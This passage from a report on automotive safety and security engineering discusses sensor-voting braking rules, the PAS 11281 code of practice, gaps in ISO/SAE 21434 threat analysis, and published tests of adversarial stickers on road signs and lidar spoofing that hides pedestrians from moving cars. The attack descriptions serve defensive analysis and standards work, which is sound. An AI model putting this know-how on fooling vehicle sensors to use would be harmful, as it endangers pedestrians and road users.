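The car usually brakes when it is uncertain, for example when a sensor reports a possible obstacle, because stopping seems cautious. If the uncertainty lasts, the car enters its minimal risk condition. An attacker who can create uncertainty can therefore stop the car without breaking into its systems. BSI describes a similar problem with systems that call the emergency services after a crash. A low threshold for calling gives the best assurance that help will come, but it also makes it easier to flood the emergency service with false calls, and blocking suspicious callers may reject a real one.

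The car has three obstacle sensors, counting its camera, which can also recognise vehicles. The makers could let the car brake hard when any one sensor reports an obstacle, when two agree, or only when all three do. Suppose, using invented figures, that each sensor misses one obstacle in 100 and gives a false report in one of every 10,000 ten-second stretches of clear road. If the errors are independent and the car drives ten hours a day, the three rules compare as follows.

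| Rule for braking hard | Missed obstacles | Needless braking | Sensors an attacker must fool to cause braking | Sensors an attacker must blind to prevent it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any one reports | 1 in 1,000,000 | About once a day | 1 | 3 |
| Two agree | 1 in 3,400 | About once in 25 years | 2 | 2 |
| All three agree | 1 in 34 | Practically never | 3 | 1 |

The last two columns always add up to four. In general, if a car has N sensors and brakes when M of them agree, an attacker must fool M sensors to cause braking and blind N − M + 1 to prevent it, so the two numbers add up to N + 1. Changing M makes one attack harder and the other easier. Adding a sensor raises the total, but this helps only if the new sensor takes extra work to attack, which a second lidar of the same type may not. BSI warns that the safety gain from redundancy may be small or even negligible once engineers account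 for the larger attack surface.

If the roadside laser creates a false obstacle, a car that brakes when any one sensor detects an obstacle will brake hard every time. A car that needs two sensors to agree will brake only if the radar or the camera also mistakenly detects an obstacle in the same ten seconds, about once in 5,000 attempts. If the laser instead hides a real obstacle, the any-sensor car misses it only when both other sensors fail, one time in 10,000, while the two-sensor car misses it when either fails, one time in 50.

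A stationary lorry is more dangerous. The planning software gives little weight to radar echoes from stationary objects, so if the laser hides the lorry from the lidar, only the camera's detection counts, and the car that needs two sensors to detect an obstacle before braking does not brake at all.

*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* describes an airbag with the same structure, which inflates only if the crash detector and the gyroscope agree. Inflating it in a parked car can injure a child, whereas if it fails to inflate in a crash, the seat belt still offers some protection. The automated car's makers could not use this reasoning, because nothing protects a pedestrian when the car fails to brake. The white paper also leaves out denial of service when it considers how an attacker might trigger a voting mechanism. That is reasonable for an airbag, which does nothing when a sensor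 goes silent. But the automated car may respond to a silent sensor by stopping, so blinding one sensor can be enough to stop the car.

A two-step rule works better than any in the table. The car slows gently when any one sensor reports an obstacle and brakes hard when a second sensor also reports it. This extends the requirement from the STPA-Sec analysis that the car slow down when the lidar and the radar disagree. Suppose the laser hides the lorry from the lidar, the radar reports it at 50 metres and the camera recognises it at 20. A car that ignores the radar's lone report is still travelling at 50 km/h when the camera recognises the lorry, and hits it at about 22 km/h. A car that slows at 2 metres per second squared after the radar's report is travelling at 36 km/h by then, and stops with about 8 metres to spare.

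An attacker with one laser can still slow the traffic. Gentle slowing gives the drivers behind time to react, so the attack causes delay more often than injury. If the laser stays on, the car must eventually do more than slow down. Stopping completely lets the attacker choose the place, perhaps a tunnel or a road that ambulances use. At walking pace the car can stop within a metre, so even poor sensor data may be good enough for it to creep to the kerb. The makers could have the car stop where it is only if it cannot reach the kerb, and have the operations centre treat repeated stops at one place as a possible attack.

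### Finding conflicts and recording the decision

All the conflicts above involve something both teams use, such as a lock, a network, a software version or the brakes. Joint reviews should therefore start from a list of these shared parts. BSI recommends looking early for interactions between safety and security policies and making experienced security staff available for the hazard analysis.

*Model-Based Safety and Security Engineering* proposes a cycle in which the safety team passes its argument to the security team, which derives an attack tree from it and adds protections. The safety team then checks whether those protections cause delays or new points of failure. In the airbag example, the security team adds a plausibility check against false commands, and the safety team has to show that the check cannot block a genuine command. The cycle repeats until both teams accept the remaining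 risk.

The white paper also shows how to quantify confidence. With its example weighting, confidence of 0.7 in the safety argument rises to 0.9 if the security assessment finds the risk acceptable and falls to 0.23 if it finds the risk unacceptable. The weight is a matter of judgement, and with a weight of zero the security assessment would have no effect on confidence, so an assessor should ask who set it.

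BSI offers a diagram for settling conflicts, with the security threat level on one axis and the safety risk on the other. The diagram generalises the aircraft gateway study's finding that no single security policy suits every situation.

| Safety risk | Threat level | BSI's guidance | Possible case in the car |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Engineers can satisfy both fairly easily. | The car drives along a quiet street. |
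| Low | High | Security dominates, and the safety analysis must show that the restrictions are acceptable. | After reports of intrusions, the car refuses remote commands. |
| High | Low | Safety dominates, and the security analysis must show that other measures cover the threats. | The doors unlock after a crash, and a camera records who opens them. |
| High | High | This is a very uncertain area that may need special capabilities, such as a manual override. | A crash signal arrives during a suspected attack, and staff at the operations centre decide about the doors. |

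The diagram helps a review team sort situations and see which analysis each one needs, but it has no scale, so the team still has to decide where "high" begins. It also helps little with emergency braking, because a car with half a second to react cannot wait for somebody at the operations centre. Its makers have to decide during design what it will do.

BSI adds that organisations should not dilute their safety responsibilities and requirements, while still recognising the advantages of security. This principle settles some conflicts. For example, if authentication makes brake commands arrive too late, the makers must find a faster method or a different protection. The principle does not settle the choice between the braking rules, because failing to stop and braking without cause are both safety hazards. BSI also concedes that its priority for safety has "conveniently ignored" the question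 of whom a system is safe for. A car that stops for a doubtful obstacle protects its passenger but may block an ambulance behind it.

Some conflicts are easier to resolve when the makers add another layer of protection. *Towards the Resolution of Safety and Security Conflicts* sorts conflicts by the stage of development and use at which they arise, and looks for solutions in defence in depth, a principle that both disciplines already follow. A car that unlocks its doors on a crash signal could also require the wheels to have stopped, so a fake signal alone would not unlock them in moving traffic. An attacker could still unlock a car waiting at a red light, and the makers would have to reduce that risk further or accept it.

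*Safety and Security Interactions Modeling Using the BDMP Formalism* ranks the risks to a system, whether accidental or malicious, and uses the ranking to decide between conflicting requirements. Whatever method the makers use, the reasons for their decision belong in the safety case. The braking rule might appear there like this.

| Element | Content |
|---|---|
| Goal | The braking rule keeps both braking hazards acceptably low, with and without an attacker. |
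| Context | The car slows when one sensor reports an obstacle and brakes hard when two agree. |
| Strategy | Comparison with the rejected rules, for failures and for attacks |
| Assumption | An attacker can fool or blind only one sensor at a time. |
| Solution | Test runs in which the makers add false obstacles to one sensor's data or remove real ones |
| Goal still without evidence | Cars that stop because of an attack do not block emergency vehicles. |

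Recording the rejected rules prevents a later engineer from restoring one of them to resolve a complaint about slow cars. Recording the assumption that no attack can fool the lidar and the camera together helps the makers recognize when to reopen the decision. If somebody demonstrates such an attack, the two-sensor threshold no longer protects against a false obstacle, and the makers have to compare the rules again.

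## What does the code of practice PAS 11281 ask for?

PAS 11281 is the British code of practice on how attacks affect road safety. Its annexes contain the advice about urgent patches and about locks that must also open. Its main clauses are for everyone who makes, runs or maintains part of a connected road system, from carmakers and lidar suppliers to road authorities and bus operators. For any product or service that matters to safety, BSI recommends an assurance case that justifies its safety while taking security threats into account, which amounts to a security-informed safety case.

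A PAS, or publicly available specification, is a fast-track document that a sponsor commissions from BSI. GEA's *PAS 11281*, a notice from a British trade body for garage equipment, explains that BSI develops these documents by consensus and that they should not be regarded as British, European or international standards. The Centre for the Protection of National Infrastructure, a government body now called NPSA, sponsored PAS 11281 in 2018. Robin Bloomfield, Eoin Butler, Peter Bishop and Robert Stroud of Adelard wrote the text, with a steering group that included McLaren, the bus company Stagecoach and the repair chain Halfords Autocentres.

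The recommendations use the word "should". BSI warns readers not to quote the code as if it were a specification, and expects anyone who claims to comply with it to be able to justify any departure.

### Where the recommendations come from

PAS 11281 was developed partly as an assurance case. Its top claim is that there is justified confidence that security problems pose no unacceptable risk to the safety and resilience of the connected automotive ecosystem, meaning vehicles and everything that supports them on the road. This claim was broken into linked sub-claims, which were used to derive principles and then recommendations. The result was compared with six existing sets of guidance, including ones for railways and nuclear plants, to check that it covered the important points.

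The published code contains the top claim but not the network of sub-claims, so an assessor cannot trace a recommendation back to the claim it supports. Annex G links the British government's principles for connected vehicles to clauses in the code, but one entry cites clause 9.4, which does not exist because the code ends at clause 8. The annex marks the principles on personal data as out of scope. A leak of a passenger's location therefore falls outside the code, although BSI notes that information about traffic movements could help an attacker pick a target.

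### The main clauses

| Clause | Subject | One of its recommendations |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | Policy, organisation and culture | A board member or equivalent is responsible for defining the policy on security-informed safety. |
| 4 | Development | The risk assessment covers hacking, manipulation of people, substituted components and physical attacks. |
| 5 | Keeping defences effective | The organisation reviews its assurance cases every year, or more often if threats change rapidly. |
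| 6 | Incidents | Staff decide within 24 hours whether a detected event is a security incident. |
| 7 | Design | Safety does not depend on the correct operation of any single component. |
| 8 | The wider road system | An organisation that finds a weakness in somebody else's product tells them. |

Clause 4 also covers attackers who do not intend to hurt anyone. For example, someone might secretly mine cryptocurrency on the automated car's computer to make money, but the mining could take processor time from the planning software and delay the brakes.

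Clause 7 affects the car's design most directly. BSI illustrates its recommendation about single components with the example of deriving a vehicle's speed from more than one source. In the automated car, only the camera reads signs, so the makers could store a map of stop signs in the car as a second source. All the sensor data also passes through one planning program, so the makers would need a separate, simpler program that can brake the car if the planner fails to. BSI accepts that the recommendation may be disproportionate for a simple part in a larger system with its own protections.

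The trust a system places in outside data should depend on how much the data affects safety and how reliable the source is. In BSI's example, a system might accept data from anyone if it has no effect on safety, require a trusted source if the effect is moderate, and require two independent sources if the data is safety-critical. A system should base a safety decision on outside information only if it can trust the source, it can verify the information, or ignoring the information would be an unacceptable risk.

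That last exception is broad. Suppose an unknown vehicle reports by radio that there is a crash around the next bend. The automated car may act on the report because ignoring a true one could kill someone. An attacker can therefore slow the car by sending a false report. The makers could extend their two-step braking rule to such reports, so that an unconfirmed one only slows the car gently.

BSI also recommends that a system should not need outside services to operate safely, and gives satellite navigation as an example because attackers can jam it. If the automated car lost the signal and relied only on wheel sensors whose error grew by 1 metre for every 100 metres driven, then at 50 km/h its position would be off by half a metre in less than 4 seconds. The car therefore needs another way to find its position, such as matching its lidar readings to a stored map. Jamming is easier to handle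 than a false signal because the car notices that the signal has gone. A false satellite position looks normal, so the car can detect it only by comparing it with another source.

### Building blocks for a safety case

Annex B explains safety cases and the CAE notation. It lists what security changes in a safety case, and much of that list follows the 2013 outline for a device. It also calls for more formal reasoning, because adding security widens the scope of the argument. The annex describes five kinds of step for building an argument, which the right-hand column applies to the automated car.

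| Block | What it does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Concretion | Makes a vague claim precise | "The car resists attack" becomes "An outsider with standard tools cannot forge obstacle data". |
| Substitution | Replaces a claim with one that is easier to support | A claim about every car becomes a claim about the test car. |
| Decomposition | Splits a claim into parts | A claim about obstacle data becomes claims about the lidar, the radar and the camera. |
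| Calculation | Works out a value from other claims | 0.1 seconds to sense, 0.3 to plan and 0.1 to apply the brakes make 0.5 seconds. |
| Evidence incorporation | Links evidence to a closely related claim | A test report supports "The testers did not manage to forge obstacle data in ten days". |

The report in the last row supports only a claim about what the testers did. To conclude that intruders cannot forge the data, the makers need a substitution, which means arguing that the testers were at least as capable as the intruders. If the makers attached the report directly to the stronger claim, an assessor could overlook the missing step.

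Annex B also quotes a draft of the revised ISO 26262, which defines a safety case as an argument that a product achieves functional safety, so the definition doesn't cover the altered sign. BSI's own recommendation is broader because it covers whether the product is adequately safe when somebody may attack it.

### What security does to an ASIL

Annex F deals with systems made from several components. ISO 26262 allows a supplier to develop a general-purpose part under stated assumptions, and the customer has to decide whether the assumptions hold. A lidar supplier might assume that stray light comes only from the sun or from other cars. The supplier's evidence could be sound under that assumption, but the maker of the automated car would still have to deal with someone aiming a laser from the pavement.

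Adding a security control can also create a fault. One of BSI's questions for such systems is whether an unreliable control makes the whole system less reliable. If the module that authenticates obstacle data crashes, the planning software receives no data, even though nobody has attacked the car.

The annex then goes through the three estimates behind an ASIL and gives examples of how an attack could affect each.

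| Estimate | Effect of an attack |
|---|---|
| Severity | One weakness affects a whole fleet, or failures coincide, such as sudden acceleration while the brakes fail. |
| Exposure | Compromises go unnoticed, and false information or multiple failures make more dangerous situations credible. |
| Controllability | The entertainment system distracts the driver, or a flood of alarms confuses them. |

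BSI concludes that an ASIL based on random failures may be insufficient, but gives no procedure for correcting it. Suppose a human-driven car could brake on one side only, and engineers rate this hazard on snow as severity S3, exposure E2 and controllability C2. These add up to 7, which gives ASIL A. An attacker can wait for snow, so its rarity no longer lowers the risk, and an analyst might raise the exposure to E4. The sum is then 9, which gives ASIL C. If the attacker also floods the driver with alarms, controllability rises to C3 and the hazard reaches ASIL D.

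SAHARA would leave the ASIL unchanged. That is closer to ISO 26262, because some of BSI's examples under exposure, such as flooding a network with messages, make a failure more likely without making driving conditions such as snow more common. But SAHARA has no way to record that the attacker chooses when to attack.

Raising the ASIL also gives only partial protection. More rigorous development removes some of the software mistakes that intruders exploit, but it does not by itself lead anyone to test the car against an attacker. For the automated car, raising the ASIL has no effect, because failing to stop in city traffic would already be rated ASIL D, the highest level.

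### The 2026 edition

In 2018 BSI promised to review the code at least every two years, but more than seven years passed before a revised edition. The reseller's page *PAS 11281:2026 Connected automotive ecosystems* (en-standard.eu, 2026) gives the release date as 7 April 2026 and the length as 82 pages. NPSA sponsored the revision. BSI offers the new edition as a free download but listed the old one at £116.

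According to BSI (2026), the 2026 edition was meant to update the code after an analysis of security standards and align it with a wider set of British standards on connected and automated vehicles. The scope clause shows more clearly what changed. The 2018 edition covered managing security risks that could compromise safety, while the 2026 edition covers including security in the management of safety risks. Broadly, security staff identify the threat, the vulnerability and possible remedies, and safety staff assess the consequences and manage the risk.

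BSI adds that this division is not fixed, since safety work can reveal new vulnerabilities and security work can reveal new hazards. The point about new hazards is a change of emphasis from Annex A of the 2018 edition, which held, as the authors had in 2013, that security typically creates no new hazards.

The focus is now on digital communication between the vehicle and the outside world, and BSI counts computer vision that reads road signs as part of this. In 2018 computer vision appeared only as an example of an innovation that could expose vehicles to new attacks. The change lets the automated car's safety team treat a stop sign as a message from outside and the sticker as tampering with it. A camera cannot check a road sign for a digital signature, so the practical way to verify the sign is to compare it with another source, such as the stored map. However, the map will not show a temporary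 sign put up that morning.

The scope does not mention sensors that detect obstacles. A lorry in the road sends the car no message, so a safety team could read the scope as covering the sticker but not the laser. The sentence about road signs was in the main text of the scope in the draft for public comment, BSI's *PAS 11281:2025 Connected automotive ecosystems* (2025), but it is in a note in the published edition. Under the 2018 edition's conventions, notes explain the code but are not part of its recommendations.

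The new scope also excludes the security of the networks used to communicate with the vehicle, probably because a carmaker does not run the mobile phone network. Carmakers should therefore assume that the network may be hostile and check each message when it arrives. The intended readers have changed slightly too, from "maintainers" in the draft to "accredited maintainers" in the final text, which seems to leave out garages without accreditation.

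### Its place beside the standard and the regulation

The 2018 edition appeared almost three years before ISO/SAE 21434. Stroud's slides *PAS 11281*, prepared for a research group on dependable computing, compare the two. The title slide is dated 29 June 2026, but the slides have a 2025 copyright notice and include an invitation to an October public review that was due in 2025. They are therefore almost certainly from June 2025 and describe a revision that had not yet appeared.

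In Stroud's comparison, the ISO/SAE standard covers road vehicles and all four kinds of harm that a TARA rates, while the PAS covers the whole road system but only safety. The standard provides a framework for managing risk, including methods for assessing it, but no guidance on particular controls, whereas the PAS gives specific advice on design and operation. The makers of the automated car could use the standard's TARA to find that somebody might falsify the car's position, and the PAS to decide that the car must not depend on a single source for its position. Stroud is one of the code's authors, but the difference he describes is visible in the clauses.

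UN Regulation No. 155 does not require anyone to use the PAS. The link is an interpretation document, which explains how manufacturers and authorities can apply the regulation. GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for Interpretation Documents for UN Regulation No. 155* (2021) records that the World Forum endorsed it in November 2020. According to Stroud, the document cites the 2018 edition in connection with three requirements:

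- For the processes that assess and treat risks, the PAS may be applicable to safety and security together.
- For the testing of a vehicle type's cyber security, manufacturers may use it to consider how safety and security interact and how to show that they have achieved the intended security.
- For protection against the risks that a manufacturer has identified, the PAS and other standards on claims, arguments and evidence may help to justify design decisions.

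"May" in each case means that an authority can accept such an argument, but a manufacturer can use something else. The third citation is the most useful for a safety case, because manufacturers can use it to present a structured argument to the approval authority. They should check the current text before relying on it, because GlobalAutoRegs reports 2022 proposals to update the document's references to ISO/SAE 21434, and GlobalAutoRegs' *Proposal for an amendment to the Interpretation Document* (2024) lists a further amendment.

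### What an assessor could check

An assessor can check whether a company follows some of the recommendations in an afternoon. The assessor can find out whether the company has a named board member, and can check its records to see whether it reviewed the assurance case in the past year, practised its incident plan and assessed suspicious events within a day. If the company delayed an update, it should have a written reason and the approval of a designated person.

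The recommendations that matter most for preventing injuries are harder to check. Each organisation decides for itself which risks it will tolerate, so two carmakers could follow the code and accept very different risks. BSI recommends independent scrutiny but lets a company use its own staff if they did not work on the product. It also advises against measures whose cost is out of proportion to their benefit. The company has to record its reasons, so an assessor can at least challenge them.

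Most published evidence of the code's use comes from the people who wrote it. In *Impact of security on safety*, Bloomfield, Bishop and Fletcher describe applying it to an experimental golf cart that uses machine learning to recognise people and vehicles. They expected the code to be "challenging for industry" and suggested that a project without the necessary processes or information could apply part of it. They cautioned that a more mature vehicle might have given different results.

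They assumed a highly capable attacker, because anyone can buy a vehicle once it is on sale and practise on it. Among other things, they recommended checking that the camera is still sending pictures and that the pictures are good enough. These checks would help against a dead camera or a dirty lens, but a stop sign with a sticker on it would pass them, because the camera is working and the picture is sharp.

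Tests of the same cart showed how much work is still needed to put the code's advice on design into practice. Bloomfield, Fletcher and colleagues (2020), in *Towards Identifying and closing Gaps in Assurance of autonomous Road vehicleS*, report that the cart sometimes judged an object at a safe distance to be too close. One such error was enough to stop the cart completely, because it could not cancel a braking command. They proposed that the cart should react only after several braking signals in a row. This would filter out a momentary error, but a laser kept on the lidar can produce enough signals in a row to make the cart brake.

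## Why can attacks on sensors escape a vehicle's cybersecurity analysis?

Analysts could correctly carry out every step of the threat analysis and risk assessment (TARA) in ISO/SAE 21434 on the invented automated car and still leave out attacks with roadside lasers and altered road signs. A carmaker would expect its security staff to have both attacks on the list of threats that the TARA produces.

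### The steps of a TARA

The analysis starts by drawing a boundary around an item, which ISO/SAE's *Road vehicles — Cybersecurity engineering* (2021) defines as a component or set of components that implements a vehicle function, such as braking. The item comprises all the electronic equipment and software in the vehicle that the function needs. According to *Security Risk Analysis Methodologies for Automotive Systems*, analysts write down the item's boundary, its functions, a preliminary architecture and their security assumptions, such as that messages are encrypted.

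They then work through the following steps, which *Automotive Hardware Attacks* (2026) summarises:

1. They list the assets and the properties of each that are worth protecting, such as confidentiality, integrity and availability.
2. They describe damage scenarios, which are harmful consequences for a road user, and rate the impact of each from negligible to severe.
3. They look for threat scenarios, in which the loss of an asset's property leads to a damage scenario.
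4. For each threat scenario they work out attack paths, the deliberate actions that would bring it about.
5. They rate the feasibility of each path from very low to high. If several paths lead to the same threat scenario, they can take the highest rating.
6. They combine impact and feasibility into a risk value from 1 to 5.
7. They decide whether to avoid, reduce, share or retain the risk.

The results go into a cybersecurity case, the standard's name for a security case. If the makers retain or share a risk, they can justify that decision there.

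An attack path has to realise a threat scenario, and a threat scenario has to compromise a property of an asset, so an attack that compromises no listed property is left out of the analysis. The table uses invented ratings to compare an intruder who forges obstacle data on the car's network with someone who puts a sticker on a stop sign.

| Step | Forged obstacle data | Sticker on a stop sign |
|---|---|---|
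| Asset | Obstacle data on the network | Camera images; the stored classifier |
| Property | Integrity | Integrity |
| Damage scenario | The car hits a lorry (severe). | The car drives into a junction and another car hits it (severe). |
| Threat scenario | An intruder alters the data. | None, because both assets are intact |
| Attack path | Through the network that delivers updates | Not analysed |
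| Feasibility | Medium | Not rated |
| Risk value | 4 | None |
| Treatment | Reduce, with message authentication | None |

### Where the two attacks drop out

When someone alters a road sign, the camera's image of it is still accurate. Nobody changed the image between the lens and the classifier, and the classifier is the version its makers released. If integrity means that nobody has altered the data without permission, both assets have kept their integrity. Only the sign was altered, and it belongs to the road authority and is outside the item. ISO/SAE 21434 allows analysts to consider systems outside the vehicle, such as remote servers, but puts them out of scope. The analysts therefore have a damage scenario but no threat to explain it.

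The laser attack is harder to classify. The lidar accurately records the light that reaches it, but some of that light comes from an attacker's laser. As in the STPA-Sec search, the result depends on where the analysts start. If they start at the lidar's output, they find genuine data, but if they start at its front window, they find a false signal entering the item, which is ordinary spoofing.

Even if analysts listed the attacks, they could not use their usual control, because sunlight reflected from a road sign carries no authentication code. A lidar emits its own light, so it can mark its pulses and check the reflections for the mark. In *On the Realism of LiDAR Spoofing Attacks against Autonomous Driving Vehicle*, Sato, Suzuki and colleagues describe several newer lidars that do this, mainly so that neighbouring cars do not interfere with each other. They explain that the marks are simple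 because a more complex mark takes more pulses, and doubling the pulses doubles the laser power, which could harm people's eyes. Using power for authentication also shortens the lidar's range.

Published examples also tend to focus on networks first. The motorway system that Fockel and colleagues analysed relies partly on cameras that detect lane markings and road signs. Their diagram shows one threat to the satellite data and one to the map data, but none to the sensor data. They meant the two threats only as illustrations, so the lack of a sensor threat is weak evidence. But in *Attacker model for Connected and Automated Vehicles*, Zhang, Labiod and colleagues (2018) criticised existing attacker models more generally as too focused on networks or on sensors. They proposed one that also covers attacks on the real scene and on the fusion of sensor data.

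### A wider reading of the standard

Analysts can also read the same text in a way that includes both attacks. ISO/SAE 21434 covers components and their interfaces, and a camera lens is an interface with the street. An item definition should also describe the operational environment and the item's interactions with it, according to *Identification and Verification of Attack-Tree Threat Models in Connected Vehicles* (2022). An asset is any object that has value, so the makers could declare the car's picture of the street an asset and its accuracy the property to protect. The sticker and the laser both reduce that accuracy, so the remaining steps would apply to them.

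The standard's definition of a weakness also helps, because it covers defects and any other characteristic that can lead to undesirable behaviour. A classifier's sensitivity to unusual patterns therefore counts as a weakness, even though its code contains no errors.

Some analyses do cover attacks on a vehicle's sensors or on the objects they detect. Laitinen (2019), in slides for the European automated driving project L3Pilot, listed lidar spoofing and tampering with road signs or lane markings. He noted that the lidar attack affects perception without making the sensor malfunction, and recommended comparing different sensors to detect it. The intruder model in *Automating Vehicle SOA Threat Analysis using a Model-Based Methodology* includes attackers who spoof sensors from outside the car, and classifies this as a violation of the integrity of safety-critical data. *Towards a Systematic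 Risk Assessment of Deep Neural Network Limitations* (2026) cites an earlier TARA of automated-vehicle perception that included adversarial attacks on traffic signs.

The standard lets a company include physical perception attacks but does not require it to. An assessor can find out how the company interpreted the standard by checking whether its list of assets stops at the sensors' output.

### What the wider reading costs

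The first drawback of treating the match between the car's picture and the street as a security asset is that integrity takes on a different meaning. Engineers can check whether a message has changed since it left the lidar, but they need another view of the street to check whether the car's picture matches it. Dirt on a sign can also spoil the match, so the security team becomes responsible for an asset that accidents harm far more often than attackers do. The safety team is responsible for most of the controls that protect it, such as a second type of sensor or a stored map.

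The analysis also grows, because anything a camera can see might carry a misleading pattern, including signs, lorries, clothing and the road surface. The car's makers need some way to limit the list of objects, for example by considering only those that change the car's speed or path.

Rating the attacks is also difficult because the standard does not prescribe a method. *Automotive Hardware Attacks* describes three that companies use. One adds up ratings for the time, expertise, inside knowledge, opportunity and equipment that an attack requires. Another uses part of CVSS, a common scoring system for software vulnerabilities. The third depends only on whether the attacker works over a network, from nearby, with local access or with physical access.

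Suppose somebody has published a sticker pattern that fools a vehicle's sensor. Using it takes a printer and a few minutes, so a method that adds up the required effort rates the attack as highly feasible. If the makers instead rate feasibility by the type of access needed, and rank physical access lowest because it usually means opening a car in a garage, the same attack gets very low feasibility. If the impact is severe, and the risk matrix gives severe impacts a 5 at high feasibility and a 2 at very low, the choice of method changes the risk value from 5 to 2. Laitinen handles one part of this problem well by rating the skill needed to devise an altered sign separately from the skill needed to put it up, which a layman might have.

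It also matters how easily someone would notice the attack. *Model-Free Stealthy Attack on Vehicle Systems and Its Implications for ISO/SAE 21434* (2026) argues that an assessment of attackers should cover how detectable their attack is and what physical effect it can have, as well as their resources and knowledge. The paper starts from cars' internal networks, but its argument also applies to the invented car. Sato and colleagues think software could recognise a laser that hides objects, because the laser leaves a distinctive scatter of random points. A sticker leaves no such trace, so it could mislead cars for weeks before anyone connected the near misses with the sign.

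### Which standard covers a misleading scene?

Several other documents might catch an attack that the TARA misses.

| Document | What it covers | The sticker and the laser |
|---|---|---|
| ISO 26262 | Hazards from malfunctions | Nothing malfunctions. |
| ISO 21448 | Hazards from functional insufficiencies | Covers the sensor's or classifier's limits, but leaves cybersecurity threats to others |
| ISO/SAE 21434 | Compromised assets in the vehicle's electronics | Covered if the makers declare the perceived scene an asset |
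| UN Regulation No. 155 | The maker's security management and the vehicle's protection | Its threat list could cover the laser, but it does not mention road signs. |
| ISO/PAS 8800 | Safety of AI components in vehicles | The misread sign is a wrong output from such a component. |

ISO 21448, the standard on the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), addresses incomplete requirements and technical limitations, as *Redefining Safety for Autonomous Vehicles* (2024) explains. A classifier that misreads a sign because of an odd pattern on it has a technical limitation, whether or not an attacker put the pattern there. *Evaluation Framework for Performance Limitation of Autonomous Systems under Sensor Attack* (2021) therefore bases its evaluation of sensor attacks on the SOTIF process. It examines which parts of a system fail when some sensors are compromised, and whether the system as a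 whole stays safe.

This is a sensible way to find out what the car will do, but a weaker way to decide whether the risk is acceptable. In the SOTIF method, engineers reduce the set of unknown hazardous scenarios until the remaining risk is reasonable. That judgement relies on how rarely the remaining scenarios occur, and an attacker can produce a rare scenario on purpose.

The threat list annexed to UN Regulation No. 155 includes false satellite navigation messages and manipulation of the information that a sensor collects. Its example of sensor manipulation is a magnet held to a gearbox sensor, which requires access to the car. Makers could extend that entry to cover a laser aimed at a sensor from the pavement. Extending it to a sticker is harder, because the camera collects the right information and the classifier misclassifies it. ISO/PAS 8800, published in 2024, covers wrong outputs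 from AI components, but it is a safety document, so a company is likely to give it to people who do not look for attackers.

An attack can therefore be left out of both analyses even when each team follows its own standard. The SOTIF team refers the sticker to the security team because somebody put it there deliberately, and the security team refers it back because it finds no compromised asset. The 2026 edition of PAS 11281 counts reading road signs as communication, so it would assign the sticker to the security team, but it would leave the laser unassigned.

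The next edition of ISO/SAE 21434 is unlikely to settle the matter soon. The first edition, from August 2021, is still current, and BSI's catalogue entry, *Road vehicles. Cybersecurity engineering* (2021), lists it as under review. In *Roadmap and development status 2nd edition of ISO-SAE 21434*, Krzeszewski (2025), a co-convener of the working group, expected work to start in 2026 and take at least three years. The group decided to keep the scope and leave external systems out, but it plans to clarify how items relate to such systems and to provide at least two worked TARA examples. An example that extended the analysis to the street scene in a camera's view would show companies the wider reading without changing the scope.

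The group also plans to merge the companion technical report on verification and validation, ISO/SAE TR 8477, into the new edition and to keep the audit guidelines, ISO/PAS 5112, separate. ISO's *Road vehicles — Guidelines for auditing cybersecurity engineering* lists a second edition that is in the approval phase. The guidelines cover audits of a company's management system, so an auditor could confirm that the company carries out TARAs without noticing that none of them includes the view through the windscreen.

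### Stickers on production cars

This omission matters if the attacks work outside the laboratory. Two studies presented at a security conference in February 2025 tested them on full-size vehicles.

Wang, Xie and colleagues (2024), in *Revisiting Physical-World Adversarial Attack on Traffic Sign Recognition*, tested four car models from the 2023 and 2024 model years, all from the 15 best-selling brands in the United States. Two of the cars could read stop signs and three could read speed limit signs, giving five pairs of car and sign. The team recreated three published sticker attacks designed to hide a sign, making a version of each with each of two publicly available recognition models. They tried each of the 30 combinations three times and counted a run as a success if the car failed to show the sign on its display when the driver needed it.

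The cars read every unaltered sign, and in 28 of the 30 combinations they also read every altered one. In the other two, the same car missed an altered stop sign all three times. The attacks' overall success rate was 6.67%, compared with an average of 51.6% in the original papers. One of the three attacks fooled none of these cars, although it had fooled a commercial car in its original paper.

This is good news for most of the cars, but 6.67% is the share of combinations that worked, not the chance that an attacker will succeed. An attacker could borrow or rent the vulnerable model, as the researchers did with their cars, try six stickers on it and keep one that always works. The TARA's rule of taking the most feasible path gives the right answer here, because the maker of that car would have to rate the threat by the two stickers that worked.

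Three runs are also too few to rule out an occasional success. A sticker that works 30% of the time would fail all three runs in about a third of tests. The team drove at 5 miles an hour on the roof of a car park in bright sun, and acknowledged that they could not do enough runs to measure the variation. They estimated that their results apply to at least 33.2% of the sign-reading cars sold in the United States in 2023. That seems too high, because the figure counts all sales of five brands and they tested one model from each of four.

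They also found a likely reason why some stickers failed. They showed a sign to a stationary car for one to three seconds, hid it for up to a minute and then drove past the spot. Three of the four car models kept the sign in memory until they had passed its position. To hide a sign from such a car, a sticker has to work at every moment when the car might recognise the sign, while a false sign has to work only once.

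Suppose a car remembers any sign it recognises and has ten chances to recognise each one as it approaches. If an attack fools it each time with probability 0.5, independently, the attack hides a real sign for the whole approach with probability 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.1%, but makes the car accept a false sign at least once with probability 99.9%. At 0.9 per chance, the hiding attack succeeds 35% of the time. The chances are not actually independent, because the camera sees the same sticker each time, so the gap between the two attacks is probably smaller. Wang and colleagues calculate that some attacks with reported success rates of 50% to 90% drop to 6.6% or less once they account for the car's memory.

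Memory does not fully explain why some models resisted the stickers. The only model without it resisted every sticker, and the model that two stickers fooled had it. The makers of the automated car could still adopt the design, but they should record it as a protection in the security case. Otherwise, a later engineer might remove it, thinking it is only a display feature. The makers would also need a separate defence against false signs, because memory makes those signs more effective.

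### A laser at 60 kilometres an hour

Earlier demonstrations of lidar spoofing on moving vehicles reached at most 5 km/h and a range of about 15 metres. Sato and colleagues tested whether the attack works at normal driving speeds. A person drove a car with a roof-mounted lidar on a private road at speeds from 10 to 60 km/h, four times at each speed. A roadside device tracked the lidar from up to 110 metres away and tried to remove a pedestrian from its data. The pedestrian stood two metres to the side of the lane.

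At 60 km/h the detection software missed the pedestrian in every measurement between 70 and 30 metres, and in 96% of those between 30 and 20 metres. The attack was no less effective at higher speeds. Sato and colleagues give a braking distance of 20 metres at 60 km/h, excluding reaction time. A car that first detected the pedestrian at 20 metres and took half a second to react would still be travelling at about 39 km/h when it reached them.

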